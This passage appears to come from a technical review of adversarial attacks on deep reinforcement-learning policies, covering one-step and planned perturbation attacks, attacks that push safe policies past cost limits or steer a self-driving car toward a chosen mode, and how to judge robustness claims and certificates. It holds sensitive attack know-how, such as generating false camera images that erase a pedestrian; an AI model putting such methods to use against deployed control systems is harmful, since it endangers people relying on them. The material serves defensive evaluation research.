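The Atari counts appear to cover a single life, not a whole game. Six steps in Pong were 9.0% of the total and five in Breakout were 4.5%, which implies totals of only about 67 and 111 steps. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25% that Lin and colleagues reported for whole episodes.

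The racing result shows why the preference gap can be misleading. The timed attack mostly perturbed the car on a straight road, where the car could earn a lot of reward and the policy strongly preferred some actions over others, but a steering error there was easy to correct. The critical-point attack came when the car was near a corner, where one wrong steering command could cause a crash.

That success didn't require the attacker to plan a series of perturbations. In TORCS, N was 1 and M was 3, so the attacker altered one action and predicted the victim's normal driving afterwards. MinQ also assumes that the victim acts normally after the perturbation, but it measures the harm in lost reward and looks beyond three steps. The critical-point attack's advantage in TORCS therefore came from a better estimate of the one-step harm and a threshold that made it wait. In the Atari games, it planned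 two perturbations together because one wasn't enough to make the paddle miss the ball.

The attacker needs to know the task well enough to define danger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead, but the predictions became inaccurate further into the future. Their formula uses the absolute change in the danger measure, so it counts a move back towards the centre of the road as damage. This matters little if the car normally stays near the centre, but a signed difference would be more reliable.

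The antagonist attack also worked on simulated robots, needing one perturbed step for a hopping robot, two for a pendulum, three for a walking robot and five for a running one. Its network takes the state as input but not the number of perturbations left, so it can't represent the best attack in the corridor, where the right choice at position 1 depends on that number. The low counts depend on forcing the chosen action whenever the attacker decides to act. To force it, the researchers used a search that aims to succeed on every input, which may require larger perturbations than a fixed limit would allow.

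### Dividing a budget among several steps

A shared budget can also limit the total size of the perturbations. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of using such a budget to change the victim's actions. The myopic action-space attack (MAS) chooses each change as if the victim will act normally afterwards, which is MinQ's objective applied to actions. The look-ahead action-space attack (LAS) is meant to choose a whole sequence of changes together.

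The main test used a PPO policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. LAS had a total budget of 3, 4 or 5 to use over each window of 5 or 10 steps. MAS had the same total split equally across the steps, so with a budget of 3 it could change each action by at most 0.6 in a 5-step window and 0.3 in a 10-step window.

At a budget of 3 over five steps, only LAS reduced the victim's reward noticeably. At a budget of 5, MAS also had a visible effect, but LAS did much more damage. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attacks. LAS was also generally stronger on a two-legged walker and three other simulated robots. All of these results cover only ten episodes each.

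Lee and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how a larger budget affects the advantage of LAS. They say the advantage becomes clearer as the budget rises from 3 to 5, but conclude from a separate study of budget and window length that it shrinks as the budget grows. Both could be true over different budget ranges. With no budget, neither attack does anything, and with a very large one, both do all the harm they can, so the gap must be largest somewhere in between. A test at a single budget is therefore weak evidence of how much looking ahead helps.

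It's less clear how much LAS really plans. Its published procedure works like this:

1. The attacker copies the victim and the environment and simulates the rest of the window.
2. At each simulated step, it uses a gradient to calculate a harmful change to the action, but advances the simulation with the victim's unaltered action.
3. It scales the planned changes to fit the total budget.
4. It applies only the first change to the real victim, subtracts its size from the budget, and repeats the process with a window one step shorter.

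The simulation never includes what happens after an altered action, so LAS can't detect that a change now would make a later one more harmful, as a push at position 1 does in the corridor. LAS calculates the direction of each change as MAS does and uses the simulation mainly to set the change's size. If the budget limits the Euclidean size of each change, LAS and MAS push in the same direction from the same state.

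Even the sizes may carry little information about later outcomes. For PPO, the attack uses the probability density of an action in place of its value. If the policy adds noise of fixed spread to a mean action, the density's gradient depends only on how far the sampled action is from the mean, so it doesn't indicate whether the lander is close to crashing.

The way LAS counts its budget can also concentrate the attack on some steps, even if they are no more dangerous than the others. In one version, LAS limits the square root of the summed squares of the planned changes' sizes, but subtracts the plain size of each change from the budget. Suppose the five planned changes are equally large and together exceed the limit. LAS then spends about 45% of the budget on the first step, 28% on the second and 3% on the last, while MAS spends 20% on each. If harm requires a change above a certain size,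 as when an engine fires only above a threshold command, this uneven spending alone could make LAS stronger than MAS.

A useful control would give MAS the same set of sizes as LAS in each window, but in random order. If LAS still did more harm, that would show that its choice of steps matters. The current experiment shows that dividing a small budget equally across steps works poorly, but it's weak evidence that planning a sequence helps.

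An attack can also be too concentrated. Lee and colleagues found that the version just described, which makes frequent changes, generally did more harm than one that usually produced a few strong peaks separated by gaps. In Lunar Lander, the strong peaks tended to switch off the engine that slows the descent, but the victim often had time to restart it before the next peak.

The experiment also shows that the lowest reward doesn't always mean the most serious outcome. Under attack, the PPO lander kept firing its engines and hovered, collecting penalties for a long time. A lander trained by a different method crashed immediately, which ended the episode before it collected many penalties. An attacker who wanted a crash would prefer the second outcome, even if the score was higher.

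### Steering the victim to a chosen state

An attacker who wants a particular outcome can assign a reward of 1 to reaching it and 0 to everything else. A one-step attacker that looks only at the immediate reward then has no basis for choosing a perturbation until the victim is one step from the target.

Counting later rewards helps only if the victim might reach the target without being attacked. Let g(s) be the discounted chance that an unattacked victim gets from s to the target. The value-aware attacker chooses the perturbation that maximizes the expected g of the next state. If the victim is good at avoiding the target, g is zero in almost every state, so nearly all perturbations look equally useless to the attacker. This happens in the corridor without slips, where an attacker who wants the victim to fall sees no benefit in the first two pushes.

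Lin and colleagues addressed this problem with the enchanting attack, which they believe was the first planned attack on a deep reinforcement-learning policy. The attacker trains a model to predict future screens from the current screen and a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. It perturbs the observation to make the victim take the first action of the best sequence. After the victim acts, the attacker plans again from the state the victim has reached, which helps the attacker recover if the victim took a different action.

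To test the attack, the researchers saved the game at a chosen moment and took random actions for a fixed number of steps. They used the resulting screen as the target, then restored the saved game and tried to steer the victim to that screen. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

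Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked victim would have ended close enough to the target to count as a success, so these success rates are hard to interpret. They measured distance by comparing screens, which can look very similar when most of the background stays the same. Targets produced by random actions may also be easier to reach than the ones an attacker would choose. The test shows that planned steering can work over dozens of steps, but the 70% figure isn't an estimate of the chance of causing a chosen disaster.

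### Making the victim pursue a different goal

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave the attacker a continuing goal instead of a single target. They attacked eight DQN policies trained to win at Pong. The attacker earned a point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end of the screen, whether or not the victim won the rally.

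The researchers placed a second neural network in front of the victim to perturb its observations. They treated the two networks as a single DQN and trained it on the attacker's reward, updating only the new network. This is a planned attack, because the training credits a perturbation with points that come later. Unattacked victims earned about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames by accident. Under attack, they earned far more, about as many as policies trained from the start to aim for the middle.

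A simpler attack sometimes worked just as well. In this version, a separate DQN that had learned to hit the middle chose an action at each step, and a single gradient calculation produced a perturbation to make the victim take it. The result depended on how often the victim obeyed:

| Victims | Training frames | Chosen action imposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained by the researchers | 80 million | 86–95% of the time | About as good as the trained perturbation network |
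| Three ready-made policies | 200 million | 49–61% of the time | Clearly worse |

The simpler attack chooses each perturbation greedily, but the action values it uses already account for future rewards. These values come from a policy that fully controlled its own actions, so they are reliable only if the attacker has nearly full control of the victim's actions. If the victim takes the intended action only half the time, a plan that needs several correct moves in a row will often fail, and a less ambitious plan might be better. The perturbation network can learn this because it is trained on the actual victim.

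The experiment doesn't prove that this explains the difference, because the simpler attack also used a cruder search and smaller perturbations. The researchers did, however, choose the perturbation size to impose the action as often as possible. A director that learned from the actions the victim actually took, as in PA-AD, would help separate weak control from poor planning.

### A target that depends on several vulnerable steps

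*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) studies the same problem in systems that combine several learned components, such as a self-driving car. The paper describes the car as moving between a few modes, including lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking and stopped. In each mode, the attacker has a known probability α of imposing a chosen action. If the attempt fails, the car behaves as usual.

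The attacker wants the car to enter a target mode as soon as possible. This would be a shortest-path problem if the attacker had full control, but with partial control it is an MDP, which Choi and colleagues solve to find the best action in every mode. The paper is work in progress, with a worked example but no experiments.

The best perturbation now may depend on the weakness of a component that isn't in use yet. Suppose the target is "stopped", and the attacker can move the car from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking. If the car doesn't stop on the next step, it returns to lane keeping. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

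| Current mode | Chance of stopping, no attack | Chance of stopping, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Decelerating | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Parking | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A greedy attacker, which is value-aware but plans only one step, clearly prefers decelerating, because an unattacked car is more likely to stop from that mode. A planning attacker chooses parking, because its next perturbation will be much more effective there. If the attacker can always impose the move out of lane keeping and γ is 0.9, the discounted value of the target is 0.46 for the greedy attacker and 0.72 for the planner.

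(Choi and colleagues' text reverses this comparison and says that the attacker will favour the mode with the smaller α. Since α is the attacker's chance of success, a larger value should be more attractive, other things being equal.)

The effect of an attack also depends on the car's normal behaviour. Making the car falsely detect a minor obstacle may be enough to start it towards a stop if it usually slows down for obstacles, but will lead it to pass the obstacle if it usually drives around them. An evaluator who tests each component separately would miss this difference, because the detection error is the same in both cases.

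The model is simpler than a real system because it assumes that a failed attack has no effect. In a real system, a failed attack could cause a third action that neither the car nor the attacker would have chosen. The researchers also point out that if the attacker has a hard deadline, the best action depends on the time remaining, much as it depended on the number of remaining pushes in the corridor.

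### Attacks that break safety limits

Sometimes a one-step attack is enough to cause a chosen kind of failure. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies policies trained to maximize reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The cost might count the steps on which a robot leaves a permitted area or exceeds a speed limit. An attacker who wants to make such a policy unsafe has to raise the cost, and lowering the reward may not do that.

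MaxDiff, for example, reduced the reward of these policies quite well but often failed to increase the cost, probably because a robot that moves badly may avoid places where it could break a limit. On one task it increased the cost less than random noise did.

Liu and colleagues proposed two attacks with more suitable objectives. One perturbs the observation to maximise the expected cost, and the other to maximise the expected reward. Maximising the reward can also make the victim unsafe, because the best safe policy already earns the highest reward possible within the cost limit. If an attack makes this policy earn more, the attacked policy must exceed the limit.

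In theory, both attacks maximise total cost or total reward over the whole episode. In practice, the researchers use a one-step version. It is MinQ with a maximum in place of the minimum, applied to the unattacked victim's action value for either cost or reward.

The table gives average results for policies without robust training. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward by running fast and incur a cost if they cross a boundary or exceed a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward by following a circle that extends beyond the safe area. "Timed MaxDiff" is a version of MaxDiff that perturbs the observation only when the victim's expected future cost is high.

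| Task | Cost, no attack | Cost, timed MaxDiff | Cost, cost-maximising | Cost, reward-maximising | Reward, no attack | Reward, reward-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184 | 184 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 1.8 | 79 | 79 | 346 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.5 | 66 | 121 | 703 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 22 | 39 | 89 | 447 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 707 | 122 |
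| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67 | 81 | 187 | 232 |

On five of the six tasks, both one-step attacks raised the cost far more than timed MaxDiff did. Choosing a suitable objective mattered more here than timing an attack with an unsuitable one. On four tasks, the reward-maximising attack also raised the reward, so someone monitoring only the reward would have seen no sign of trouble.

The reward-maximising attack caused nearly twice as much cost as the cost-maximising one in Ant-Run, and more than twice as much in Car-Circle, so aiming directly at cost did not produce the strongest attack. One plausible reason is that a safe victim rarely incurs any cost, so its expected cost is almost the same for most actions and the attacker can't easily tell which ones would raise it. Reward varies at every step, and in these tasks maximising it leads the victim towards the limits.

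In the two exceptions, an attack meant to raise reward lowered it, by about a third in Car-Circle and by more than four-fifths in Drone-Circle. An exact one-step attacker with this aim can't lower the expected discounted reward if it is allowed to show the true observation, for the same reason that exact MinQ can't help the victim. Errors in the learned Q or a poor search are likely causes, although the table reports total reward and the guarantee applies to discounted reward. In Drone-Circle, timed MaxDiff also caused more cost than either of the newer attacks, so an evaluator should test several objectives.

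Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much cost one perturbed step can add. If changing the observation by ε changes the action probabilities by at most Lε in total variation distance, and no step costs more than C, the added cost is at most

2Lε [ pC + γC/(1−γ) ]

where p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. They infer that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That's sensible advice, but the bound hardly supports it. At γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99C and the first is at most C, so reducing p to zero lowers the bound by 1% at most.

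### When a better score makes greedy choice sufficient

Greedy choice works for a distant target if the score gives the right amount of credit for getting closer. Suppose the attacker receives a reward hₜ at step t, which may be zero until the victim reaches the target. Give each state a score φ(s), and add a bonus for moving to a better state:

hₜ + γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)

When we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel, as the values did in the proof of the performance difference lemma. If the scores are bounded and the episode continues indefinitely, only −φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every attack from that starting state, so the bonus doesn't change which complete attack is best, although it does change what a greedy attacker chooses at each step.

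The ideal φ is the attacker's own value under the best attack, which makes the greedy choice optimal. A cruder score is enough if it ranks the best available perturbation first in every state. In the corridor without slips, φ can simply count the positions the victim has moved towards the drop. A greedy attacker with this score pushes three times, ignores the decoy that trapped MinQ, and reduces the victim's return from 10 to 2.71.

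Straight-line distance to a target is a riskier choice. In a maze, the victim may have to move away from the target to get around a wall, but a greedy attacker that always reduces the distance will hold the victim against the wall. Using the length of the shortest open route avoids this problem if the attacker can impose every move. If it can't, the score must also reflect which moves it can induce, as the car example shows.

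An attacker can make a victim break a safety limit by pushing it toward higher reward, as happened in most of Liu and colleagues' tasks. This works when the actions that earn more reward also bring the victim closer to the limit. If the dangerous state lies in a direction that earns no reward, the same attack will lead the victim away from it.

When an attack allows few perturbations, the score must also include the value of saving one for later. In the corridor with one push left, pushing at position 1 shortens the victim's survival by 88 steps, but saving the push for position 2 shortens it by 808. A greedy attacker that subtracts 808 from the harm of pushing now will correctly wait. With two pushes left, this calculation is wrong because a push at position 1 makes the second push more likely to succeed soon. The attacker must compare W₁ after a push with W₂ after waiting, and calculating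 those values requires the planning that the greedy rule was supposed to avoid.

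## Judging a claim that a policy is robust

Every attack an evaluator runs puts an upper limit on W*, the victim's return under the best attack. If a robot scores 3,000 points under MaxDiff, the best attack within the same budget leaves it with 3,000 or fewer. Even a crude attack therefore refutes a claim of robustness if it does great harm. If an attack does little harm, the evaluator still doesn't know how low a better one could push the return.

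### What a passed one-step test establishes

In principle, a one-step test can also give a lower limit on the victim's return under attack. Suppose the evaluator knows Qπ exactly and checks every state that an attack could lead to. If no single perturbation in any of those states lowers the victim's expected return by more than c, the performance difference lemma implies that no attack, greedy or planned, can lower it by more than c/(1−γ). The policy is completely robust within the budget if c = 0, and it can lose at most 10 if c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

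Real tests are much weaker than this. They rely on an estimated Q, and their gradient search may miss the worst perturbation. They also cover only the states the tested attack leads to, so they can miss a danger elsewhere, as MinQ missed the drop in the corridor without slips.

Passing a test therefore supports only the claim that, for a given ε, criterion and search, the victim's average return from its usual starting states stays above a certain number. That is useful if the likely attacker has no better method, but a defence can pass the same test without becoming much safer.

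### Why training against a one-step attack can hide a weakness

Many defences train the victim on perturbed observations, which one-step attacks can produce with little computation. The victim learns to withstand the perturbations this attack produces in the states it leads to. Testing the victim later with the same attack mostly measures how well the training worked.

The decoy in the corridor without slips shows how misleading this can be. MinQ used the decoy at every step and cut the return from 10 to 5. Suppose the victim then learns to ignore the decoy. By MinQ's criterion, no perturbation at position 0 now offers a gain, so MinQ makes none, and the return under MinQ rises from 5 to 10. But three pushes still reduce the return to 2.71, as they did before.

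Sun and colleagues found a milder version of this in the Atari game BankHeist. They trained one A2C policy against MinBest and another against MaxDiff, then attacked both with ε = 1/255.

| Victim | No attack | MinBest | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,228 | 972 | 1,095 | 436 |
| Trained against MinBest | 948 | 927 | 936 | 704 |
| Trained against MaxDiff | 743 | 702 | 752 | 529 |

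The policy trained against MinBest lost only 2% of its score to MinBest but 26% to PA-AD, the planned attack. The training did help, since under PA-AD this policy scored 704 points and the ordinary one 436. But a reader who saw only the MinBest score would have had reason to think the problem was almost solved.

The gap is much larger for some simulated robots. SA-PPO, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, penalises the victim during training if a permitted perturbation could change its action a lot. ATLA-PPO alternates between training an SA-RL attacker and training the victim against it. The version in the table also gives the victim a memory and uses SA-PPO's penalty. PA-ATLA-PPO, Sun and colleagues' defence, trains the victim against PA-AD instead.

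| Robot and defence | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| Walker, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker, ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker, PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
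| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

An evaluator who ran only the two one-step attacks on Ant would have concluded that SA-PPO keeps about four-fifths of its score in the worst case. One of those attacks, MaxDiff, raised the score. PA-AD, with the same budget, reduced the score to −1,296. ATLA-PPO scored 4,136 under Robust Sarsa but only 220 under PA-AD, although it had been trained against a planned attack. That attack was SA-RL, which is relatively weak on Ant, so ATLA-PPO had probably not been trained against a strong one.

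No single attack reliably shows a policy's worst case. On Walker, Robust Sarsa hurt ATLA-PPO more than SA-RL did, even though Robust Sarsa is a one-step attack. On Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO withstood PA-AD quite well but lost more than half its score to SA-RL. Both policies did relatively well against the kind of attacker they had trained with.

Averaging over attacks can also give the wrong ranking. Sun and colleagues summarise each defence by its mean score across five disturbances, including random noise. On Walker, SA-PPO has a higher mean than ATLA-PPO (3,259 against 3,178), but its lowest score is worse (1,042 against 1,224). The lowest score is the better summary because an attacker who knows which attack works best will use that one.

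### Greedy worst-case reward

A test can also fail to find harm because its gradient search is poor. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a measure that needs no such search, called greedy worst-case reward. It applies to victims that choose from a short list of actions, and it works like this:

1. For each action, calculate a lower and an upper limit on the network's output over all permitted observations.
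2. Discard any action whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, because no permitted observation can make the victim prefer it.
3. Of the remaining actions, take the one with the lowest Q in the true state. For a policy without Q values, take the least probable one.
4. Add the reward, move to the next state and repeat until the episode ends.

Suppose the outputs for three actions can range from 8 to 10, from 7 to 8.5 and from 3 to 6. The highest lower limit is 8, and the third action's output can't reach it, so only the first two actions remain possible. The procedure takes whichever of these has the lower Q in the true state.

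This measure is close to a MinQ attack that can force any action on the list. The limits come from interval bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network and tends to widen the range at each layer. The list may therefore include actions that no real perturbation can cause, which makes the measure too pessimistic. The measure can also be too optimistic because it chooses greedily among the listed actions.

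Exhaustive search removes the second error. It follows every possible action from every state it reaches and keeps the lowest total reward. If the victim and the environment are deterministic, no attack within the budget can reduce the reward below this total. But with two possible actions at each of 80 steps, there are about 10²⁴ sequences to search.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two methods on the first 80 frames of Freeway, recording only whether the victim earned its first point. The methods agreed in every episode at three of the five perturbation sizes. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too optimistic in the remaining three. The result is good, but it covers only one game, and it is weaker evidence about full episodes because 80 frames give an attacker little time to set up later harm.

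The measure can still expose a weakness that an ordinary test misses. In the next table, the one-step attack uses ten gradient steps to search for any observation that changes the victim's action, with ε = 1/255. RADIAL is Oikarinen and colleagues' own defence. For the DQN and A3C victims here, it penalises overlap between the output ranges of different actions, and the penalty is larger when the victim rates one action much higher than the other.

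| Game and victim | No attack | One-step attack | Greedy worst case | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| BankHeist, ordinary A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0% |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 852 | 71.8% |
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong, RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |

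SA-DQN is the counterpart of SA-PPO for DQN victims. In RoadRunner, the one-step attack barely lowered its score, yet its greedy worst case was zero. That doesn't prove that an attack can reduce the score to zero. Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to attack an SA-DQN policy in the same game at the same ε, and the policy still scored 38,652 points. The true worst case could be anywhere from zero to about that figure. A low greedy worst case is therefore a reason to look harder for an attack.

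### Certificates for actions and for total reward

The last column of the table gives the action certification rate, the share of steps at which no permitted perturbation can change the victim's action. If every action in a run is certified and the environment is deterministic, an attack can't change the run. SA-DQN reached 100% in Freeway and Pong, and its greedy worst case equalled its normal score in both games.

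A rate below 100% is much weaker evidence about total reward. A policy with certificates for 98% of its actions has 20 unprotected steps in an episode of 1,000, and one altered action may lead to states where few actions have certificates. A lower rate can also be harmless. RADIAL-A3C had certificates for only about three-quarters of its actions in Pong but kept a perfect score in the greedy worst case, presumably because the unprotected choices didn't matter.

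All these certificates hold only for the stated ε. SA-DQN's 100% certification rate in Pong was for ε = 1/255, and a one-step attack at ε = 5/255 reduced its score from 21 to about −20.

A certificate for total reward guarantees a minimum reward over the whole episode, even if individual actions change. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides both kinds of certificate. One of its methods for certifying total reward searches the tree of actions an attacker might cause, so it faces the same rapid growth as exhaustive search.

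Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number the victim observes. Let p be the chance that the noisy victim reaches a chosen total reward when nobody attacks. Let B be the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all its perturbations. The chance of reaching the same reward under attack is then at least

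Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 0.99 and B equals σ, the victim still reaches the reward with a probability of at least 0.91.

An attacker that adapts over time makes such a guarantee harder to prove. For an image classifier, the attacker fixes a perturbation before the noise is drawn, so the noisy input is a Gaussian with a shifted mean. During an episode, the attacker can use the victim's responses to earlier noisy observations to choose the next perturbation. Later shifts can therefore depend on earlier noise, and the standard proof no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds against such an attacker.

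The budget for a whole episode is a severe restriction, though. An attacker who can make a perturbation of Euclidean size ε at each of T steps needs B = ε√T. If the attacker can change each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari input, scaled from 0 to 1, by 1/255, the perturbation at one step has size 0.66, and 1,000 steps need a budget of about 21. To keep B/σ at 1, the victim would have to add noise about 21 times as large as the full range of brightness, which would hide the game. Certificates of this kind suit small or rare perturbations much better than attacks on images at every step.

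### Defences under longer-horizon attacks

Belaire and colleagues designed their defence around the victim's uncertainty about its true state. It estimates how likely each state within ε of the observation is to be the true one, then calculates how much less reward the chosen action would earn, on average, in those states than in the observed one. The discounted sum of these differences is a form of what they call counterfactual error. Training reduces this error while raising the ordinary return.

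The A3B version of the estimate assumes a greedy attacker, one that changes the victim's behaviour as much as it can at each step. It therefore gives less weight to a candidate state if a one-step attacker there could have changed the behaviour far more with a different observation. An attacker that plans ahead may accept a smaller change now to do more harm later, so the results against PA-AD, a planned attack, are the more demanding test. The table compares A3B with WocaR, an earlier defence that trains on an estimate of the worst-case return.

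| Robot and defence | No attack | MaxDiff | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 5,220 | 3,530 | 3,475 | 4,148 |
| HalfCheetah, A3B | 5,538 | 4,986 | 5,110 | 4,478 |
| Walker, WocaR | 4,594 | 3,928 | 3,944 | 3,895 |
| Walker, A3B | 5,341 | 5,025 | 5,292 | 4,931 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3,136 | 1,510 | 2,647 | 2,387 |
| Hopper, A3B | 3,766 | 3,370 | 3,465 | 2,580 |
| Ant, WocaR | 5,421 | 3,520 | 4,004 | 2,779 |
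| Ant, A3B | 5,580 | 4,071 | 4,418 | 3,205 |

A3B did better than WocaR in every column. Under PA-AD, it kept 92% of its score on Walker but only 57% on Ant. Under MaxDiff, it kept 73% on Ant.

The WocaR rows cast doubt on the planned attackers, because PA-AD did less harm than either one-step attack on HalfCheetah and much less than MaxDiff on Hopper. A smaller budget or too little training would explain this. Belaire and colleagues trained each PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes, which is at most 500,000 steps if an episode is one run of up to 1,000 steps. Sun and colleagues used 2 million steps for the first three robots and 5 million for Ant. The 500-episode attackers did reduce ordinary PPO policies to between −388 and 427 points, but success against an undefended policy doesn't show that an attacker has had enough training for a defended one.

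Some defences keep learning after deployment, which complicates the comparison. Protected, another method in the study, prepares several policies and adjusts the weight on each after every episode, for up to 800 episodes. Under PA-AD on HalfCheetah, it scored 4,411 with this adjustment and 2,331 without it. The higher score might be relevant to a game, but a car can't crash hundreds of times while it adapts. The attacker also stayed fixed while the victim adjusted, and an attacker that adapted too might do more harm.

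### Perturbations linked over time

A temporally coupled attack has a limit on how much its perturbation may change from one step to the next, as well as the usual limit on size. The current choice of perturbation then restricts later ones, so the attacker's MDP must include the previous perturbation in the state. A greedy attacker may be unable to reach the perturbation it needs in time.

With the same ε, requiring perturbations to be coupled can't make the best attack stronger. A policy that withstands every uncoupled attack therefore also withstands every coupled one, but a defence trained only on coupled perturbations could fail when the perturbation changes abruptly. A coupled attack may still be easier to train, or harder for the victim to detect.

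*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes GRAD, a game-theoretic defence developed alongside such attacks, as potentially more robust but computationally demanding and unable to scale to images. The paper also tests a coupled version of PA-AD on another defence, DP-DQN, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations from the image before the victim acts. In Freeway, with ε = 15/255, the victim scored 28.5 points under the coupled attack and 29.0 under ordinary PA-AD, a difference well within chance over ten runs.

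DP-DQN looked secure against all the attacks that add a limited amount of noise to the pixels. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a new, realistic screen, steered towards one that makes the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. In a driving simulator, for example, it can erase a pedestrian from the camera image. SHIFT chooses its perturbation greedily and uses value estimates to do so, but it can choose from a much wider set of images than the noise attacks can.

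| Attack on DP-DQN in Freeway | Score |
|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 |
| SHIFT-O, consistent with the true history | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I, consistent with the false history already shown | 10.6 |

A one-step attack did far more harm here than a planned attack because it could make changes that the planned attack could not. DP-DQN's high score under PA-AD was evidence only about small pixel changes, not about false images in general. The paper says that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts rewards by more than half. In Freeway, though, four of the five defended policies attacked with SHIFT-O still scored more than half of the 34.1 that an ordinary DQN scored without an attack.

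A reported attack frequency can also understate how many observations were altered. When SHIFT-I attacks only 25% of the steps, it still shows generated screens on the other steps to keep the false history consistent. DP-DQN scored 7.4 in this test, lower than when SHIFT-I attacked every step. SHIFT-O shows the true screen between attacks, and limiting it to 25% of the steps raised DP-DQN's score from 21.8 to 28.0. An evaluator should count every altered observation, including those that aren't meant to cause an immediate mistake.

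### An evaluation procedure

The cheapest attacks should come first, because one success is enough to refute the claim.

1. **State the claim.** Specify the permitted perturbations, the number of steps the attacker may alter, what the attacker knows and wants, and the lowest acceptable return.
2. **Measure the baselines.** Record the return without an attack and under random noise. Use the version of the task that matters in deployment. The Atari tests of SA-DQN and RADIAL gave the victim one frame instead of four, which Sun and colleagues think makes robust training easier.
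3. **Run several one-step attacks.** Use MaxDiff, MinBest if the actions form a list, and a value-aware attack with a Q learned from the finished victim. Try several values of ε and give every attack the same thorough search. If any attack brings the return below the acceptable level, the claim has failed.
4. **Calculate limits where possible.** For a short list of actions, find the certification rate and the greedy worst-case reward.
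5. **Train planned attacks.** Use both PA-AD and SA-RL if the victim's network is available, with several training settings and random starts for each.
6. **Test the rest of the claim.** Add rare, targeted or coupled attacks, and realistic false images, if the claim covers them.
7. **Repeat the strongest attack.** Run it on new episodes, then train new attackers against other copies of the victim produced by the same training method.

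As in the earlier comparisons, the attacks must have the same budget, distance measure, search effort and freedom to skip a step.

A planned attack is most important when one-step attacks do little harm, especially if the victim trained against them. It is also worth running when the greedy worst-case reward is low, when an attack raises the return, or when the victim recovers slowly or not at all after a disturbance. It is unnecessary when a one-step attack has already refuted the claim, or when certificates cover every action in a deterministic task.

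Another reason to continue testing is that one-step attacks produce very different scores. Sun and colleagues attacked a RADIAL-DQN policy in RoadRunner at ε = 3/255, using the same 30-step search for every attack. The policy scored 39,102 without an attack and 39,866 under MinQ, so an evaluator who used only MinQ would have found no weakness. It scored 18,994 under MaxDiff and 9,808 under MinBest. PA-AD reduced the score to 1,366.

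The clearest sign of an under-trained planned attacker is that it does less harm than a one-step attack with the same budget and options. An attacker that does about as much harm as random noise is equally suspicious. The evaluator should also save the attacker at several points during training, as Belaire and colleagues did, and test each version. If the victim's return is still falling at the last saved version, training stopped too early. If different random starts give very different results, more runs may find a stronger attack. A return that has levelled off is weaker evidence that training succeeded, because an attacker can also get stuck.

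When a planned attacker shows these signs, the evaluator can train it for longer or start it from the best one-step attack. A better search for perturbations may also help. For example, Sun and colleagues used 30 gradient steps in PA-AD instead of one against defended Atari victims, whose actions were harder to change.

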